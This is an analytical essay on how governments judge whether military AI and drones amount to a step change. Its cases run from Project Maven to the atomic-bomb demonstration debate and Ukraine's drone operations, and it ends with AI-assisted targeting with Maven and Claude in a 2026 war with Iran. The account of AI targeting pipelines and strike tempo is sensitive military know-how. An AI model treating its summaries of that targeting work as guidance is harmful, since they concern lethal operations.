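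Two episodes could have stood out. The first was the war in Ukraine, which Kraus says was arguably Maven's breakthrough. From the spring of 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help find Russian targets and passed their locations to Ukraine. It passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. Maven then spread throughout the US armed forces, which suggests that the results persuaded many officers to adopt the software. Few outsiders could have reacted, because the US military called the targets "points of interest" to avoid implying that it was fighting Russia, and the programme's budget was classified.

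The second was Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. A hundredfold reduction in staff looks like a step change, although the comparison spans two decades and the officers who took part had been using the system since 2020.

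Some sceptics changed their minds. Kraus writes that a pointed critic of Maven took over the agency that had absorbed much of its work in 2022, and was fully convinced within a few years. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, meaning a formally approved item in the Pentagon's budget. By then, the armed forces were treating the software as ordinary equipment, though many of their own troops had once rejected it.

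Maven does not prove that gradual change prevents alarm, because US officers had little reason to fear their own side's system. They might have reacted differently if they had discovered that China had spent nine years building it. A foreign government that learned about Maven only in 2026 might well see a step change, even though US officers had experienced it as routine upgrades.

### How much of the gain came from AI?

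Officials who agree that a capability has jumped may still disagree about whether AI caused it. This is particularly hard to settle with Maven because its AI models detect and label objects, while more conventional software combines data from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources.

Cukor said in an interview that, before such systems, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If those rough figures are right, a system without AI that did all the collecting could let the same analysts do about 33 times as much analysis, while an AI that did all the analysis instantly but none of the collecting would save only 3% of their time. In practice, the two jobs overlap, since AI also helps to sort incoming data. But a large part of Maven's advantage could come from connecting databases that should have been connected years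 earlier.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called Maven "revolutionary" in March 2026 because it let officers use a single system to get from spotting a target to attacking it. They had previously used eight or nine systems and moved information between them by hand.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said in The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* that claims about Maven might be overstated, and that much of the American advantage came from the amount of data and the skill of the users. Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that AI need not be the reason for the high number of strikes in the 2026 war with Iran.

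Hardware also contributed. Ukraine found it much easier to strike the targets that Maven identified after the United States supplied HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher for satellite-guided rockets. Someone counting destroyed Russian vehicles could not tell how many of the losses were due to the launchers and how many to the software.

An exercise could separate these causes by giving teams of equal skill the same data and weapons, and switching on the AI detections or language models for only some of them. The Scarlet Dragon comparison instead set a modern targeting cell against one from 2003, which also had older sensors and slower communications.

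If the models explain most of the advantage, officials should fear that a rival with similar models could catch up soon. A rival could not catch up quickly just by acquiring a better model if the advantage comes mostly from good data and experienced staff. Probasco suspects that China already has something like Maven.

### China's hypersonic test in 2021

Officials can also disagree about an event outside AI that is clearly more than a routine upgrade. On July 27, 2021, China launched a missile that travelled around the world and released a hypersonic glider, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on its way down. No country had sent such a weapon all the way around the Earth before, according to VOA's *US Defense Secretary*. The weapon missed its target by several kilometres. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

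The Financial Times revealed the test in October and reported that it had surprised US intelligence officials. Axios' *Top general* (2021) reported that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "very close" to a Sputnik moment, comparing it to the shock of the Soviet satellite launch in 1957.

A week later, Milley qualified the comparison. He said the test was not a Sputnik moment in a narrow sense, because Sputnik had been completely new and the United States had worked on hypersonic missiles for years. But he argued that, together with four decades of other Chinese advances, the test was evidence of a shift in world power (Bertuca, 2021, *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*).

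Not all of Milley's colleagues agreed. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin declined to use the term and said the Pentagon was looking at China's capabilities as a whole, according to VOA. White House press secretary Jen Psaki said Milley's remark expressed general concern about China's military modernisation, according to CBS News. General John Hyten, the second most senior US military officer, said in an interview for CBS News' *No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic weapons* that Sputnik had created a sense of urgency and this test had not, although it probably should have. In the previous five years, China had carried out hundreds of hypersonic tests and the United States nine.

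Outside analysts were split as well. Joshua Pollack, an expert on nuclear proliferation, told Axios that the technology was "old hat" for the United States, which had developed something similar for the Space Shuttle in the 1970s. Acton (2021), in *China's Tests Are No Sputnik Moment*, pointed out that China had been able to hit the United States with nuclear warheads since the 1980s. The only US system for defending the country's own territory against missiles was designed to stop North Korean missiles and could not have stopped a Chinese attack. Acton noted that it makes no difference to a resident of northern Virginia which kind of missile delivers the warhead. But Brookes, in *China's New Weapon Just Upped Global Threat Level*, saw the test as the latest in a series of wake-up calls about China's military build-up.

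Much of this disagreement comes from different baselines. Pollack compared the test with what the United States had already built, and Acton compared American vulnerability before and after it. By both measures, little had changed. Milley and Hyten were more concerned with the pace of China's programme, and Hyten also thought the new weapons might be meant for a surprise first strike. In the terms of the Bayesian example, the two pairs were testing different hypotheses. The launch was strong evidence that China was advancing quickly, but almost no evidence that American cities were newly vulnerable.

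Austin, Milley and Hyten chose different words even though their posts all gave them access to highly classified intelligence, so secret information does not explain why they differed. Some of the difference may have been political, since a defense secretary who announces a Sputnik moment will face questions about what the government plans to do. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report similar disagreement among people forecasting the arrival of general AI, who often reach very different conclusions even when they have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

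A striking drone test would probably cause the same kind of argument. An engineer might ask whether the software used a new method, while an air defence officer would ask whether existing defences could still stop the drones. An analyst who follows the rival's programme would compare the result with the last forecast. The engineer and the officer could disagree, since the software could defeat the defences using familiar methods or fail to despite being highly original.

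### Are drones a revolution or an evolution?

Scholars have argued for years about whether drones have already caused a step change in warfare. *The drone revolution?* describes the debate as polarised between proponents and sceptics.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tests three popular claims, that drones favour the attacker because they slip past air defences, that they let weak states match strong ones cheaply, and that they make close combat unnecessary. It argues that air defences and electronic jamming can stop drones, that drones depend on expensive supporting equipment and well-trained crews, and that troops on the ground can still hide. Others had cited the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh as proof of a revolution, but the paper finds that none of the three wars supported the claims. It describes drones as the latest stage in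 a contest between hiding and finding that has shaped air warfare since at least the 1960s.

The article's evidence concerns large drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly at medium altitude for long periods. It is less relevant to officials judging the small, cheap attack drones that later became common in Ukraine, where one drone can chase a single soldier.

In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Stephen Biddle, a defence scholar at Columbia University, estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones helping to find targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds fired. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First, and Biddle saw a steady rise of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year. Tank losses were not exceptional either. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of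 their original tanks in a year and a half, but in 1943 Germany lost 113% of the number it had at the start of the year. Biddle argued that armies adapt by spreading out, taking cover and jamming the enemy's signals.

This method is useful because it states the expected trend and checks a new war against it, but the result depends on how one draws the line. A straight line through the figures for the two world wars alone would have predicted about six casualties per hundred rounds in Ukraine, and the estimate for Ukraine is about a third higher. All these figures are approximate, and the one for Ukraine relies on the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of Russian casualties. The difference could be real or an error in the data.

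Another problem is that Biddle measured casualties per artillery round, which does not capture soldiers killed by drones alone. The New York Times reported in 2026 that small attack drones eventually became more lethal than artillery in Ukraine. The trend in casualties per round can look smooth even while a new weapon overtakes artillery.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, also judged that drones had brought evolution rather than revolution to the war in Ukraine, and noted that Ukraine could not fully match Russia's purpose-built military drones. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, recalled the historian Jeremy Black's remark that the age of cavalry was really "the age of bad infantry". Drones may likewise seem dominant partly because the armies they face cannot move and fight together well. This is another dispute about how much of a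 weapon's success to attribute to the weapon itself.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, takes a position between the two camps. He believes the character of warfare has changed and calls the new era one of "precise mass", in which almost any country, and some militant groups, can make large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he gave the example of the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, who fired drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 at US warships. The Navy shot them down with missiles that cost $2 million each, 40 to 100 times as much.

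Horowitz dislikes the word "revolutionary" and would rather ask what is changing and by how much. In the 1990s, American strategists debated whether precision weapons and computers amounted to a "revolution in military affairs", and by Horowitz's account the discussion got lost in arguments about the definition. In 2025, Horowitz and two co-authors nevertheless described recent Ukrainian and Israeli drone operations as a turning point, according to CSET's *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025).

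Biddle and Horowitz disagree less than their language suggests. Biddle looks at how deadly the fighting is and finds continuity, whereas Horowitz looks at who can afford precise weapons and what it costs to stop them, and finds a large change. Both could be right, so an infantry commander and a finance official could reasonably disagree about whether the same report on Ukraine described a step change.

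Precise mass is also weak evidence about advanced AI. It depends partly on autonomy, but at least as much on commercial factories and guidance technology that is about 50 years old. As Horowitz says, nobody needs ChatGPT to launch a precision weapon. An official could be alarmed by cheap drones and still learn very little about where AI is heading.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Horowitz expects AI to change armed forces even more than precise mass has, but thinks the change is unlikely to show up in a single dramatic event. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compared AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, general-purpose technologies that improve many other things instead of doing one job as a missile does. Horowitz repeated the comparison in 2026, telling The New York Times that nobody talks about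 an electricity arms race.

On this view, armed forces gain most from a technology when they reorganise around it, which can take decades. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz therefore doubts that any one AI breakthrough will permanently reshape the world, and expects a long competition in which countries that fall behind can catch up. Others believe that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence could keep its rivals from catching up.

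Even a general-purpose technology that develops slowly can cause a sudden shock. The internal combustion engine was more than 60 years old in 1940, when German forces that combined tanks, aircraft and radios defeated France in about six weeks. The technology had developed in full view, but the way Germany used it caught its opponents unprepared. Analysts who track only the quality of a rival's AI models could similarly miss a change in how its forces are organised.

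Some authors think the most important change is in who makes decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that military AI is more than a technological evolution because it selects the information and options that commanders see. Annett and Giordano both work at the US National Defense University, though they write in a personal capacity. Manson's interviews partly support this concern. In one, as Kraus relates, an officer described accepting an algorithm's suggestions in rapid succession. If human judgement is being reduced to quick approval, that could be a profound change, but it would not look impressive on video and would barely show up in statistics on drone performance.

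### How officials choose which evidence to trust

Unlike the official in the Bayesian example, the officials whom the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied in government archives did not weigh every piece of evidence by the same rule. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) proposes the "selective attention thesis", which holds that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different signs of an adversary's intentions. Leaders rely on their existing theories and on vivid personal impressions, such as those from private meetings with the other side's leader. Intelligence agencies concentrate on the adversary's military forces, which they have the staff and expertise to measure. The paper examines British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies.

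Yarhi-Milo studied judgements about an adversary's intentions, not about whether its technology had leapt ahead. If the same habits apply, analysts should notice a software-only improvement first, because they track a rival's forces and can compare the new performance with the old. A president or minister might need to see something more vivid, or might dismiss the analysts' report because it conflicted with a settled view of the rival. A single demonstration could therefore alarm one part of a government but not another.

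There is little direct evidence on how officials judge military AI. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers studying at American war colleges in 2023. Their trust in AI-enabled systems depended partly on whether the system was lethal, how precise it was and how closely people supervised it. The survey is useful for judging whether officers would accept AI in their own forces, but an untrustworthy system can still give a rival a large advantage.

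In a much larger experiment, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among people with more knowledge. Officials who know only a little about AI might likewise be too easily impressed by a demonstration, but the experiment did not test officials. Most officials also have advisers, classified reports and time to discuss what they have seen.

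Exercises can bring the right people together without measuring their beliefs. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes an April 2025 meeting in Washington where more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society considered how AI might affect the command of nuclear weapons. They worked through four imagined scenarios, including an AI arms race and one in which humans kept control. The organisers wanted to prompt discussion of risks and policies. To learn what officials would treat as a step change, they would have had to ask participants what they expected, show them a result and then ask again.

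No public study appears to have done this with serving officials and a military AI demonstration. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that, for general AI, governments build monitoring systems that can detect sudden jumps as well as extend existing trends, and agree on triggers for reassessing their plans. One of their examples is an AI that can complete a software project lasting several weeks by itself. A comparable trigger for drones might be a new program that repeatedly beats five identical aircraft running the best earlier software.

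## What does use in real combat add to a test or a parade?

In June 1945, scientists on the American atomic bomb project disagreed about whether the United States should demonstrate the weapon before using it. Some thought an explosion in front of witnesses would be warning enough, while others did not believe any test could end the war. Their disagreement is relevant to military AI because officials who dismiss an impressive drone test might take the same drones more seriously after a battle.

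### The dispute over demonstrating the atomic bomb

Seven scientists at the University of Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished the Franck Report on June 11, 1945. They proposed exploding an atomic bomb in a desert or on a barren island while representatives of the Allied countries watched. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could consider an attack, provided that the American public and the other Allies approved.

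The Franck group was thinking mainly about the years after the war. Its members believed other countries would soon work out how to build a bomb and that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. They expected a surprise attack to ruin the chances of an agreement, because few governments would trust a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, since ordinary air raids had already burned down much of its largest cities.

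The scientific panel of the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on atomic policy, took the opposing view. Its members were Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. On June 16, the panel reported that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. It acknowledged that scientists were divided but sided with those who thought an attack would save American lives and make future wars less likely.

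The panel's reply was brief, but officials had already discussed the practical objections at the end of May. The bomb might fail in front of its audience. If the United States announced the location, Japan might shoot down the aircraft or move Allied prisoners there. An explosion over empty land might leave Japan's leaders unimpressed.

The Franck group cared most about how the bomb would affect foreign governments with which the United States would later have to negotiate, while the panel was thinking of Japanese military leaders who had kept fighting after the destruction of Tokyo. A test in the desert could have convinced the foreign governments but not the Japanese military. When Compton polled 150 of the Chicago scientists in July, 46% favoured a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 26% favoured a demonstration in the United States with Japanese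 representatives present. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective.

Even the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not fully settle the argument. After Hiroshima, the chief of Japan's naval staff maintained that the Americans could not have many more such bombs. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after the first attack, and historians still disagree about whether the bombings or the Soviet declaration did more to bring about the surrender. The Franck group correctly predicted an arms race, but a demonstration might not have prevented one, because the Soviet Union already had spies in the American project and a small programme of its own.

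The United States did hold a public demonstration in July 1946, when it exploded two bombs among a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll, with journalists and foreign observers watching. The first bomb was about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, but it missed its aim point by about 650 metres and sank only five ships. William Laurence, a reporter who had also witnessed the attack on Nagasaki, wrote that the world's awe of the bomb had largely given way to relief. Observers had based their expectations on the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the explosion fell short of them. This supports the panel's fear that a test might not impress, though observers of a test before Hiroshima would have had no earlier atomic attack to compare it with.

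### How military innovations become known and spread

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) describes more generally what happens after a military innovation appears. Horowitz calls this first appearance the "debut". SMA (2020), a research programme for the US military, summarised a talk in which Horowitz divided the process into invention, incubation, implementation and diffusion. The debut comes when a force moves from mainly experimenting with the innovation to putting it into practice.

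An innovation can debut outside combat. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship armed mainly with very large guns, in 1906. Rival navies began building similar ships years before any of them fought a major battle, because naval officers could see the guns and work out what they would do to an older ship. Nobody can judge a drone's software by looking at the drone, so combat may matter more to the debut of military AI than it did to the debut of battleships.

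A weapon's debut can come later than its first use in combat. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz treats suicide bombing as a military innovation that matured in Lebanon in the early 1980s. Other groups had used the tactic before Hezbollah, but Hezbollah ran the first sustained campaign and became internationally notorious after it bombed a US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983. Horowitz chose this point because of the casualties, the media coverage and the attacker's status as a nonstate group. By this reasoning, an AI weapon could be used in combat for years before its debut if only the units involved knew what it had done.

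Once others know about an innovation, Horowitz argues, its spread depends mostly on two things. One is how much it costs. The other is how far an organisation has to change its training, doctrine and structure to use it. Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combines the two in a grid:

| | Little organisational change | Major organisational change |
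|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Chemical warfare: fast spread | Blitzkrieg and suicide terrorism: medium spread |
| High cost | Nuclear weapons: medium spread | Aircraft carrier warfare: slow spread |

A software upgrade for drones already in service might belong in the top left cell, because copying code costs almost nothing and crews could keep their routines. Maven belongs further to the right, because a headquarters has to reorganise its work to benefit from it.

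Copying is only one possible response. Lin-Greenberg also lists countering the innovation, joining an alliance and staying neutral. Chavez, reviewing *The Diffusion of Military Power*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier. Most governments understood what carriers could do, but answered with submarines and anti-ship missiles because these were much cheaper than a carrier fleet.

Even states that decide to copy what they saw may get only part of it. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and volunteers in the 1990s, but still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in 1998. Horowitz calls this direct diffusion. In indirect diffusion, a group models its actions on reports of what others have done, and foreign officials who follow a war through videos and news reports are learning this way. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* says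 that weapons spread fairly easily through sales and imitation, while the doctrine for using them spreads much more slowly.

In a statistical analysis of 233 terrorist groups, Horowitz found that younger groups were more likely to adopt suicide bombing, and he attributed this to their greater flexibility. Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, point out that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted it formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those groups may have wanted to use the tactic from the start, so the data cannot separate the ability to adopt an innovation from the desire to. Research on warning shots faces the same difficulty if it counts drone purchases after a war, because an army that buys none may have been unimpressed, or it may have been alarmed but too poor or too rigid to act.

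### Why combat is more convincing

Combat involves an opponent who is trying to make the weapon fail. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, Ruzic (2026) argues that laboratory results predict combat performance poorly because controlled tests cannot reproduce an enemy's countermeasures. Russia displayed an armed robot vehicle, the Uran-9, in its Victory Day parade in May 2018, but spectators could not learn from the parade how it would perform in combat. When Russian forces tried a vehicle of this kind in Syria, it lost its control signal and missed targets, The New York Times reported.

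Combat also produces losses that other governments can count and compare with their own equipment. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 strikes by Russia's Lancet attack drone by mid-2024, according to Ruzic. Each Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, and many of its targets were worth millions. An official whose army owns the same howitzers or radars can see the danger without understanding the drone's software.

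Combat results are hard to stage entirely, because the enemy would have to cooperate, but a military can much more easily choose which ones to report. Russia claimed that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, but outsiders cannot check how many failures it left out. If Russia had counted only half of all launches and all the uncounted Lancets had missed, the true rate would be 39%. Neither rate would measure the AI's contribution, because people piloted the early Lancets and Russia added autonomous targeting later.

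Captured weapons can provide better evidence than either side's videos. By early 2025, Ukraine was using Bumblebee drones, which can complete the final part of an attack autonomously. Ruzic reports that Russian technical analysts examined captured ones, praised their components and warned that the technology would prove effective. They had no reason to flatter a Ukrainian weapon, although they may have had reasons to ask for more money to counter it.

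Finally, use in combat lets an official imagine being the next victim. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, the retired general Jack Shanahan, who helped create Project Maven, said he was shocked that nobody had yet attacked the United States as Ukraine had attacked Russia's bomber bases in 2025. He doubted that Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, would solve the problem, and thought that cities and states would need their own measures to detect and stop drones. A test at a foreign range would be unlikely to make anyone think about defending a particular American city.

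### The 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the US Army

The 1973 war is an example of a foreign conflict that changed an army's plans. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6. Egyptian infantry carried Soviet-made Sagger missiles, which a soldier steered towards a tank with a joystick and a trailing wire. Anti-aircraft missiles kept much of the Israeli air force away. In under three weeks, Israel lost about 100 aircraft and hundreds of tanks. The two sides together lost more tanks than the US Army had in Europe.

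General William DePuy, who ran the US Army's new Training and Doctrine Command, had officers visit the battlefields and interview Israeli commanders. In 1976, the army published a new version of its main field manual, FM 100-5. It taught that modern weapons could hit almost anything their crews could see, and that the army would have to win the first battle of its next war because it might not have time to recover from a defeat.

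The 1973 Arab-Israeli war was persuasive partly because it closely resembled the one the US Army expected to fight. Arab forces used Soviet weapons, while Israel had many American tanks and aircraft. General William DePuy already wanted the army to turn from Vietnam back to the defence of Europe, and the war gave him strong evidence for that change. It is hard to know how far the army would have moved without him.

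Some of the army's first conclusions did not last. Later analyses suggested that guided missiles had destroyed only a minority of the Israeli tanks lost, and Israeli units soon learned to suppress missile crews with artillery and infantry. Critics thought the 1976 manual was too defensive, and in 1982 the army replaced it with a doctrine that emphasized attack more. Real losses had convinced officers that war had become deadlier, but officers could not learn how to respond from the losses alone.

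A person guided each Sagger all the way to its target, so no AI was involved. For military AI, the precedent mainly shows that an army can respond within three years to a war it did not fight in, when the losses are visible, the equipment is familiar and its leaders want change.

### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Azerbaijan's victory over Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh gave officials a much larger collection of footage. During the 44-day war in the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan published videos of drone strikes almost daily and showed some on large screens in its capital, Baku. The open-source analysts at Oryx count only losses they can see in photographs or videos. Shortly after the ceasefire, they had identified 185 destroyed or captured Armenian T-72 tanks and 182 artillery pieces, compared with 22 lost Azerbaijani tanks.

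These counts are fairly good evidence of a one-sided defeat, but they are biased towards weapons that carry cameras. A drone records its strikes, while an artillery crew usually doesn't film the tank it hits 20 kilometres away. Drones also guided artillery fire, so a video may not show which weapon did most of the damage.

AI played a small part in the war. Crews on the ground remotely piloted the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, the war's best-known drone, and chose its targets. Azerbaijan also had Israeli Harop attack drones, which can home in on radar signals, as the older Harpy does, or be steered by an operator using a camera. Autonomous radar homing was already decades old. The war was a warning about weak air defences and poorly hidden vehicles rather than a demonstration of modern AI.

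In the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine's TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles and air defence systems. Once Russia had organised its air defences, the large, slow drones became easy to shoot down, and Ukraine mostly stopped using them for strikes near the front. An official who had concluded from Nagorno-Karabakh that every army needed TB2s would have been wrong within two years. It would have been correct to conclude that tanks needed better protection from the air, although the main threat came from much smaller drones.

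### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched Operation Spider Web against Russian bomber bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from the border. Ukraine's security service had smuggled small drones into Russia inside wooden cabins on trucks. The cabin roofs opened by remote control near the bases, and 117 drones took off. Ukraine said it had prepared for about 18 months and had hit 41 aircraft, causing $7 billion in damage. US officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed around ten.

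Even by the lower estimate, the loss was serious, because Russia no longer builds some of the bombers. The operation took place far behind the lines and used cheap drones that many groups could obtain, so other governments could hardly dismiss it as a product of conditions at the front. Some national security specialists related it directly to their own country. Shanahan, for example, feared a similar attack on the United States.

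The role of AI is less clear. Ukrainian pilots flew the drones over Russian mobile phone networks. The security service said that if a drone lost its connection, AI software could take over and fly it along a planned route to its target. Engineers had reportedly used old bombers in a Ukrainian museum to teach the software where the aircraft were most vulnerable. There is no public data on how often the software took over, so it may have been essential to several hits or only a backup.

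The surprise came mainly from getting the drones so close without anyone noticing. Much of the operation could still have worked with ordinary remote control and a good connection. It gave officials good reason to inspect trucks and build aircraft shelters, but they would have learned much less from it about the progress of AI.

### Robot assaults in 2026

Ukraine's ground robots come closer to the popular image of AI warfare. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and small drones but no infantry. In the summer of 2025, another brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in April 2026 that Ukraine had captured a position with uncrewed systems alone. He also said Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months.

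The number of missions is probably better evidence of change than the captured position. A brigade can prepare carefully for one assault, whereas 240 missions a day require factories, spare parts and many trained crews. But most of these missions deliver supplies or evacuate wounded soldiers, so the total is weak evidence of robots' ability to fight. The Ukrainian General Staff credits robotic platforms with cutting casualties by as much as 30%, but it has not published a comparison separating their effect from the effects of better fortifications or fewer infantry attacks.

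Human operators control most of the robots through video links. Like remotely operated bomb disposal robots, these machines can keep soldiers out of danger without being autonomous. Aerial drones are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations panel heard that one Ukrainian operator might control five to ten drones at once, but that there was still no clear example of an intelligent swarm in combat. Autonomy was spreading quickly in both Ukrainian and Russian drones by then, so later operations may involve much more AI than the early ones did.

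The videos are more striking to the audience than software in a headquarters. An infantry officer who watches soldiers surrender to a robot can picture their own unit doing the same. But the officer may also see a machine that saves soldiers' lives and want one.

### AI in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Steven Feldstein, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that AI had assisted more than 13,000 strikes in about 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. He said that Ukraine and Israel had already used AI targeting, but that nobody had seen it used so openly or on such a scale. In his view, the campaign showed other armed forces how useful the technology could be to a major military.

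The figure did not come from an official report, and "AI-assisted" could mean that a model found the target, ranked it on a list someone else had made, or only helped write the order. These uses differ greatly in how much the result depended on AI.

#### What Maven and Claude did

US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used the Maven Smart System with a military version of Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Shanahan said Maven's early computer vision work was still at the centre of the system. Feldstein explained that Claude and Maven together could draw conclusions from far more information than people could read, and turn those conclusions into targeting packages for human operators to approve.

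A Pentagon official gave the public a glimpse of the process a week into the war, at a conference that Palantir streamed online. The New York Times described how an officer used a mouse to select a row of white trucks in a satellite feed. The software then went through the following tasks within seconds:

1. It suggested a weapon.
2. It calculated how much fuel and ammunition the strike would need.
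3. It weighed the cost.
4. It produced a plan for the strike.

The system could also rank targets by priority. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, summed up the human's role as "left click, right click, left click".

That presentation was an exhibition, even though it took place during a war. It showed how the software was supposed to work on an example chosen in advance, so viewers could not learn from it how often officers in the Middle East followed the software's advice or how often that advice was good.

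Claude's contribution is even harder to judge than Maven's. Shanahan noted that a language model might do routine work, such as helping to draft an order, or might help to prioritize targets and plan attacks. The second use worried him much more, and he was not convinced that anyone had independently tested the models for it before their use in combat. He would have preferred a period of experiments first. If he is right, the campaign was more a first real trial of the system than a demonstration of something already proven.

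#### How much time people had to decide

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people made the final decisions to strike. Shanahan divided targeting into finding a target, nominating it and approving it. AI can help with the first step while a senior commander remains responsible for the last. Planners prepare deliberate targets, such as known bases, in advance. But dynamic targets appear during the fighting, and a commander may have only a few minutes to approve a strike on one.

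Around 1,000 strikes took place on the first day. Feldstein estimated that this would leave about 70 seconds for each decision if officers considered them one after another. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the time is slightly longer:

86,400 seconds / 1,000 strikes ≈ 86 seconds per strike

At the average rate over the 38 days, the time per strike rises to more than four minutes. But several teams can review targets at once, and with ten teams, each would have had about 14 minutes per strike on the first day. Many of that day's targets had also probably been on file for months. The calculation shows why Feldstein and Shanahan worried about rubber-stamping, but it doesn't prove that it happened.

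A missile strike on a school in Minab on the first day shows how hard it can be to tell what AI did. Shanahan stressed that he had few facts, but his instinct was that people had failed to correct an old entry in a target database and that AI was not the root cause. He thought a better AI system might have identified the school from publicly available maps.

#### How much credit AI deserves

Cooper attributed the pace of the campaign partly to "advanced A.I. tools", but the United States also had many aircraft, plenty of precise weapons and decades of experience. In the first month of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, long before Maven, the US-led coalition used almost 20,000 guided bombs and missiles. That total can't be compared directly with a count of strikes, because a single strike can involve several weapons, but it shows that large air campaigns were possible without language models.

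This is some evidence for Emelia Probasco's objection that claims about Maven may be overstated, and that data and skilled users deserve much of the credit. Shanahan, who has more reason than most to defend the project, also thought it fair to ask how much of the system was AI and how much was conventional software for combining data.

Speed was also an incomplete measure of success. Shanahan questioned the value of boasting about 1,000 targets a day, since ten well-chosen targets might achieve more. Feldstein said he did not know the error rate in Iran, and that the information was either classified or had never been collected. Press reports had put the rate for similar Israeli systems in Gaza at around 10%. At that rate, 13,000 strikes would include 1,300 errors, but there is no public evidence that the rate applied to them.

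Shanahan wanted the Pentagon to compare how people, machines and people working with machines had performed. Such a review could answer much of Probasco's objection. It would have to include people's mistakes, because a 10% error rate would be alarming if officers normally got 2% of targets wrong but encouraging if they got 20% wrong.

#### Iran's drones

Iran gave its own demonstration with much less sophisticated technology. It launched thousands of cheap drones, most of them on pre-programmed routes. As far as Shanahan could tell, they had no AI. The drones still struck an Amazon data centre and energy facilities in the Gulf. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, said the attacks had probably set back Qatar's production of liquefied natural gas for years.

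Officials could therefore draw two different lessons from the war. A defence planner in a rich country might be most impressed by Maven, while one in a small Gulf state would have better reason to worry about the drones. McAuliffe also said there were credible early reports that Russia was returning improved versions of Iran's drones with AI-assisted guidance, which could make the two lessons harder to separate.

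China may have found the American campaign against Iran less surprising than the public did. Probasco studied thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and found that China was building systems that mirrored American ones, including a network that would let a sensor in one part of the world direct a weapon in another. Chinese analysts who already knew how such systems worked could still have learned from the fighting how fast the United States could use them in a long campaign.

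### Why combat does not settle the matter

Observers can watch a war closely and still decide that its lessons don't apply to them. European armies sent officers to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, where they saw machine guns and trenches inflict heavy losses on attacking infantry. Many concluded that determined attackers could still win, because the Japanese had won. Their armies suffered enormous losses in similar attacks in 1914.

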